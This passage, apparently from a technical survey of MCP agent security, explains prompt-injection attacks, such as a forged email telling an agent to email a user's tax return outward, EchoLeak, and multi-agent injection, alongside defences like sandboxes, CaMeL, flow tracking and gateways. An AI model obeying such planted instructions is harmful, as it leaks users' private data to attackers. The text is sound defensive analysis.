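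A delay can reveal request forgery even when the attacker sees no reply. *Exposed by Design* reports that one server took 11.9 seconds to respond when its tool was pointed at the cloud metadata service, compared with 0.3 seconds for a test address. This is good evidence that the server tried to contact the service, but not that it received any credentials.

Clients can have the same flaw. In *MCP Security Research*, felixbillieres reports that when a server refused a request and named an authorization document, the Python and TypeScript SDKs, Claude Desktop and Claude Code fetched the document without checking its address. A malicious server could therefore make the user's computer send a request into the user's network, although the attacker would not see the response. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate, which suggests somebody had already found the problem.

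### Weaknesses attributed to the July revision

The flaws in Google's Toolbox and in Letta were in working software. Most of the weaknesses that security companies attribute to the July 2026 revision are still predictions. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, published their list for the internet company Akamai before the revision came out, and they demonstrate no attack on a real server. Each weakness also requires a developer to make a mistake:

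| Feature | Predicted attack | Necessary mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Handles and `requestState` | Take over another user's work | The server doesn't check the owner or detect changes |
| `_meta` block | Claim to be an administrator | The server trusts a field that the client wrote |
| Method and tool name in headers | Show a gateway one call and the server another | The server skips the required comparison |
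| Tool arguments copied into headers | Read secrets in proxy logs | The developer marks a secret argument for copying |
| MCP Apps | Run a planted script in another user's panel | The server puts outside content into the page without cleaning it |
| Tasks | Start many expensive jobs and disconnect | The server sets no limits |

Zavodchik and colleagues also credit the revision with removing some attacks. Attackers can no longer steal protocol sessions, because the revision eliminated them, and a compromised server can no longer interrupt the user with questions at arbitrary moments.

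Kale goes further and calls a handle planted or read through prompt injection "a valid credential". This is true only if the server doesn't check who owns the handle, and Kale's article describes no case of an attacker using a stolen one. The prediction is still reasonable, because Huang, Dai and colleagues found that many developers have neglected similar checks.

A malicious script in an MCP App can do harm without escaping the sandboxed frame that separates it from the rest of the application. Suppose the coffee shop's panel displays customer reviews and one of them contains a script. The script can replace the panel with a false login form. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that it could also send out any data the panel shows. Users may be less suspicious of such a form than of one on an unfamiliar website, because it appears inside an application they trust.

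## Defences outside the model

Developers can't fix prompt injection by changing one line of code, as they can with a command injection, so they also have to limit what the model can do when an attack succeeds.

Training, detectors and labels around untrusted text make a model harder to deceive. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, note that these measures generally rely on learned behaviour, so they provide no hard guarantee. An attacker needs only one wording that the training or the detector doesn't catch, and David C points out that an attack can be rephrased in infinitely many ways. In large-scale tests, attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded at least some of the time against every leading model tested.

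Lower attack rates are still worth having, but David C warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He advises developers to assume that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and to restrict those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

Suppose a user who is renovating a kitchen has an agent that can read email, search private files and send email. The user asks it to summarise the builder's latest message and send the summary to Lena, the user's partner. An attacker has forged that message. Most of it is about tiles, but one paragraph contains instructions for AI assistants to find the user's latest tax return and email it to an outside address. Assume that any model that reads the paragraph follows those instructions.

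### Sandboxes and outbound network limits

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system restricts what a program can do. It might let the agent's software open only one folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The user has to trust the software that enforces these limits and every service on the approved list, but doesn't have to trust the model.

If the sandbox contains only the renovation folder, the agent can't open a tax return elsewhere on the computer. The network limit also blocks an upload to the attacker's website. It doesn't block the email, because the agent needs to reach the email provider, which delivers messages to whatever address the model writes. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) shows that a rule about destinations checks where data goes but not what the agent sends. A local sandbox also doesn't restrict access to files behind a remote MCP server,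 where the access token's scopes determine what the agent can read.

Any approved service that accepts data from outsiders can be used to leak private data. PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork used Anthropic's own API in this way. Lumenova AI (2026) describes an earlier case, EchoLeak, in which a hostile email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data through a Microsoft Teams address that its security policy allowed. A network limit wouldn't have stopped `postmark-mcp` either, because the copied emails left through the same service as the real ones.

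Operators can also make configuration mistakes. An executive of the security firm Mitiga writes in a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that Anthropic ran tests on machines with live internet access because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

A sandbox needs no extra calls to a model, so it adds little to the running cost. How much it reduces task success depends on which connections the work requires, so a single average across different tasks would be of little use. An agent that summarises local files may lose nothing, while one that compares tile prices at unfamiliar shops can't work with a short list of approved sites.

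### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A planner can call tools but never sees untrusted text, and a reader sees the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts this into practice by having the planner write a short program. For the summary, the program might be:

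```python
message = get_latest_mail(sender="builder@tiles.example")
summary = reader("Summarise this message", message)
send_mail(to="lena@home.example", body=summary)
```

The planner writes the program before the agent fetches the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. The reader may obey the attacker's paragraph, but it can only return text. The program has no line that searches the private files, so it never reaches the tax return, and it sends the summary to the address the user gave.

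This design trusts the user's request, the interpreter and the tool definitions. Trusting the tool definitions is a weakness with MCP, because a poisoned definition reaches the planner directly. Separating the two models therefore doesn't replace checking and pinning definitions.

The attacker can still control what the summary says and could, for example, use it to tell Lena that the builder has a new bank account. The email can also influence which part of a program runs. If the planner writes "if the builder proposes a meeting, add it to the calendar", the attacker can trigger a calendar entry but can't add an action that the planner left out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering.

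Developers can reduce this influence by limiting what the reader may return. In an email example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the reader extracts the sender's address, and the injected text can't change the subject or body of the message the agent sends. *L3M* (2026) sets a tighter limit for an agent that sorts bug reports. An isolated reader answers one question about each report, and the software accepts only one of three fixed words as the answer. A hostile report can pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information to the agent per call, if delays and errors reveal nothing more. That is too little for a useful summary, and the protection disappears if the agent opens the report itself.

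#### The price of planning first

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with its data policies switched off, so their results mainly measure the effect of planning before reading. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks that several agents carry out together, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so it may shrink further as models improve.

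Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds no floor plan in one folder can try another, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planner anticipated the problem. The planner also has to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers added it to every tool description. MCP has a field for this, `outputSchema`, but servers don't have to fill it in.

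#### Agents that give instructions to other agents

The protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In one test, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants' details, which were in a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent got the details from a database agent and inserted the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole message as trusted, so it followed the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

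The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, uses two channels between agents. One carries instructions to the receiving agent's planner, and the other carries data from tools, which that planner can't read. In tests of five models on 949 attack cases each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, adding the second channel reduced task success by another 3.2 points on average.

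The zero is weak evidence for these defences, because the benchmark uses fixed attacks and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without them. GPT-4.1 is a better test, because 36.1% of attacks succeeded against it when it was undefended. That rate fell to 0.5% with CaMeL and to zero with multi-CaMeL.

### Tracking where data came from

Planning first prevents an attacker from adding actions, but the planned actions may still use data the attacker chose. Suppose the user says, "Send the kitchen floor plan to the supplier the builder names in his email." The planner writes:

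```python
message = get_latest_mail(sender="builder@tiles.example")
address = reader("Extract the supplier's email address", message)
plan = get_file("floor-plan.pdf")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=plan)
```

Every line follows from the user's request, but whoever forged the email can still choose who gets the floor plan. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Because `address` comes from the email, the interpreter marks it as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call based on these labels. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would refuse this call. Another might allow a private file to go only to people who already have permission to read it.

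This works best if the software tracks each value separately. When one model reads the email and writes all the tool calls, anything in those calls might depend on the email, so the software has to treat even an address that the user typed as suspect. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls this over-tainting and says systems that keep data in variables, as CaMeL does, reduce it. *Tether* (2026) instead applies labels to file and network operations. For example, it can stop an agent that has handled secret data from copying that data into a less protected file outside its workspace.

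#### What flow tracking misses

Flow tracking lets bad information through if the policy permits it. The system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tracks data without a separate planner and completes about as many tasks as CaMeL. Only one attack got past it. A user asked for a room at one hotel, whose reviews contained a planted recommendation for another. The agent booked the right hotel but repeated the reviews to the user. The policy allowed this because the reviews were public, but the benchmark counted it as a successful attack.

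The labels can also be wrong. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect dependencies. If a program changes a value only when an email contains a certain word, an unchanged value reveals that the word is absent, but the interpreter may still label that value trusted.

Missing rules are a more ordinary problem. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that protection declined roughly in proportion to the share of rules missing, and that extra layers of defence couldn't make up for a missing policy. One configuration had a harm score of 0.39 when the software tracked 60% of untrusted data, and 0.69 when it tracked none, the same score as a system without tracking.

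#### Three estimates of the loss

Most published tests of flow tracking use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated email, chat, banking and travel services. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on this benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss was much larger in *SPA* (2026), where adding flow control to an agent that already planned before reading lowered task success from 53.0% to 29.0% and the attack success rate from 0.4% to zero. Planning had already stopped nearly all of these attacks, but flow control might be more useful against attacks designed to manipulate data.

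Such policies can block legitimate work. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL and their extension of it blocked the same 17 plans. Both systems blocked six of 16 banking tasks but none of 20 travel tasks, so an average can hide a serious problem for one kind of work.

CaMeLoT, the extension, checks the planner's program before any of it runs. In the floor plan example, it would trace `address` back to the email and reject the program without opening the message or paying for a call to the reader. It then sends the planner the violated rule with a request for a new version. It can also check the order of steps, such as whether a program requests approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. It can't check facts known only while the program runs, such as who currently has access to a shared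 file. It could fully reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL policies on tool calls, so the checks made during the run are still needed.

### Removing capabilities during a session

A simpler method lets one model use all its tools until it reads something untrusted, after which the host removes some of them. David C recommends a version from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. In this version, a model that processes someone's text keeps only the privileges that person would have. For example, the user wouldn't let a stranger search their files or send email in their name, so an agent that has read a stranger's email may not do so either.

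In the kitchen example, the host disables file search and sending as soon as the agent opens the forged message. The planted paragraph can then affect only the summary. But the agent can no longer send that summary to Lena, which is half of the user's request.

The rules in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) are less rigid. After reading untrusted content, the agent can still summarise and classify text, but risky actions are refused or need approval. The agent can save ordinary files, but the software labels them as derived from untrusted text. Full capabilities return only when the host clears the context or a check outside the model approves the content. Under these rules, the host could interrupt the user just once, to ask whether to send the summary to Lena.

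Disabling file search would come too late if the agent had opened the tax return before the email, because the return's contents would already be in the context. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an earlier system, FIDES, whose policy forbids consequential calls once untrusted content is in the context and forbids sending confidential data to any destination not already cleared to receive it. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), a session's classification rises with the most sensitive resource the agent has opened, and an attempt to upload restricted data ends the session.

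Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a rule of thumb for the same problem. An agent should have at most two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but also covers actions such as deleting files. An agent without access to private data can still post spam in the user's name, so the diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) goes too far in labelling every pair "Safe".

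#### What has to be right

The host has to know which content is untrusted and which tools are risky, but a malicious server can mislead it with false annotations. The policy should take effect whenever untrusted content arrives, even if nothing looks like an attack. *SafeHarness* (2026) disables destructive tools and then network tools only when it detects an attack, so all of them stay available during an attack it misses.

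*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested its enforcement layer as if the model had already been deceived, by inserting the attacker's tool calls directly into 609 combinations of task and attack. Eighteen attacks (about 3%) still succeeded, four of them because the policy had no rule against a particular combination of actions.

Removing tools adds almost no overhead. It disrupts work more when the agent often has to act after reading strangers' text, as an email assistant does all day. If the assistant handles 40 emails and a quarter of them need a reply, the user has to approve ten messages or start ten new sessions.

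### When the task depends on the email

Suppose the builder's email is genuine and the user tells the agent, "Do whatever he asks." The builder wants the floor plan and the signed quote sent to a supplier. The user wants the email to determine what the agent does, but strict separation prevents this.

The sandbox allows the message, but it would also allow a forged one. The planner can't write a complete program because it doesn't have the builder's request. It could prepare for a few likely requests, such as sending a file or arranging a meeting, but not for every possible one. Flow tracking blocks the supplier's address because it came from the email. A session policy has already disabled file search and sending.

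A genuine request and a forged one can contain the same words and need the same actions, so stricter rules can't reliably separate them. They differ in whether the builder wrote the message and whether the user would agree to the request. Checking the sender helps establish who wrote the message, but an attacker may have taken over the builder's account.

The agent can instead ask the user a specific question, such as "Send floor-plan.pdf and signed-quote.pdf to orders@supplier.example?" If the user agrees, the policy can accept the address. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, defence systems often use human approval this way when an action violates a policy. People still approve things they shouldn't, but this question names the files and the recipient.

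Developers can skip some checks for harmless actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* exempts reading from its destination check, since reading changes nothing, and requires only the user's consent for calendar entries. Text in a tool result never counts as that consent, so an attacker can't approve an action by planting text there.

### What MCP defences cover

CaMeL and most of its successors are research systems. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) mapped 13 defences built specifically for MCP, both products and research tools, to 49 types of attack. They assigned each attack to the part of the system that could stop it earliest, then judged which defences were designed to detect, block or limit it.

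| Part of the system | Highest share of attack types covered by one defence | Defences covering none, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 44% | 5 |
| Host application | 38% | 3 |
| Client and SDK | 36% | 5 |
| Server and tool execution | 50% | 3 |
| Network | 50% | 10 |
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | 4 |

Existing defences concentrate on tools and their definitions, which are easy to inspect. Eleven of the 13 defences cover tool poisoning, but none covers what Rostamzadeh and colleagues call control-flow hijacking, in which planted text redirects the agent's sequence of tool calls. CaMeL addresses that attack by separating the planner from the reader, but it wasn't designed for MCP and isn't among the 13.

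The percentages are rough. They count types of attack, regardless of how common each is, and reflect what a defence is designed to do, because Rostamzadeh and colleagues didn't measure how well any of them works. Their tables also disagree about ToolHive, a system for deploying and managing servers. It has the 100% for registries in one table, but the attack-by-attack table shows it covering no registry attacks. The next-best defence for registries, a scanner called MCP-Scan, has 83% in both tables.

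The figures for the network are also inconsistent, but they all show very little coverage. That gap may be less serious than it looks, because ordinary web encryption already protects remote connections against one of the four network attacks, the interception of messages. The weak coverage of hosts is more worrying, because only the host has the whole conversation, which makes it the best place to enforce most of the policies described above. Rostamzadeh and colleagues likewise recommend stronger policy checks, narrower permissions and better audit records in the host.

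### Advice from public bodies

In his advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if it can't tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution. He also recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failures may reveal them early.

In January 2026, the AI centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how developers could monitor and constrain the environments in which agents run, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*. NIST released a concept paper on agent identity in February, which drew more than 600 responses.

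Those responses shaped ten principles that NIST published on 27 October. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever started it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. Organisations should keep the agent's permissions separate from its decisions and record its actions in a log the agent can't alter. NIST considers that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and wants deterministic access decisions, meaning the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. It also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't meet every principle.

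Another NIST document from October, written with the NSA and CISA, is less relevant to everyday agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes its ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. The Mitiga executive complains in TechRadar that the document's definition of an incident leaves out actions caused by prompt injection, and that its monitoring list omits access tokens. His company has an interest in the subject, but the omission of access tokens matters for deployed agents, which act through them.

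### What gateways enforce

A company can apply some of this advice through a gateway, a program that handles every call between its MCP clients and servers. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe three such products. MCP-Gateway, from Lasso Security, applies central access rules and blocks unauthorised tools. MCP Guardian, from eqtylab, adds approval steps and audit records. MCP-Guard looks for known attack patterns, then uses a trained detector and finally a language model for uncertain cases.

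MCP-Gateway and MCP Guardian are therefore designed to enforce part of what NIST and David C recommend, namely restricted access, approval and records kept outside the model. MCP-Guard relies more on detection, so it has the weaknesses of other detectors. None of this shows how well companies configure their gateways, and an approved tool can still do harm. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

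A gateway normally receives a tool call and its result but not the conversation that led to them. In the kitchen example, it receives a request to send a file to an address, with nothing to show whether the address came from the user or from the email. Allowing only addresses in the user's contacts would stop the tax return from reaching the attacker, but it would also stop the floor plan from reaching a new supplier. If the host reads local files with a built-in tool, that action doesn't pass through the gateway.

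A gateway would also have difficulty removing tools after an untrusted read. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed protocol sessions, so a request no longer shows which conversation it belongs to, and the host would have to supply that information. Without it, one suspicious email could cause the gateway to restrict every agent the user runs.
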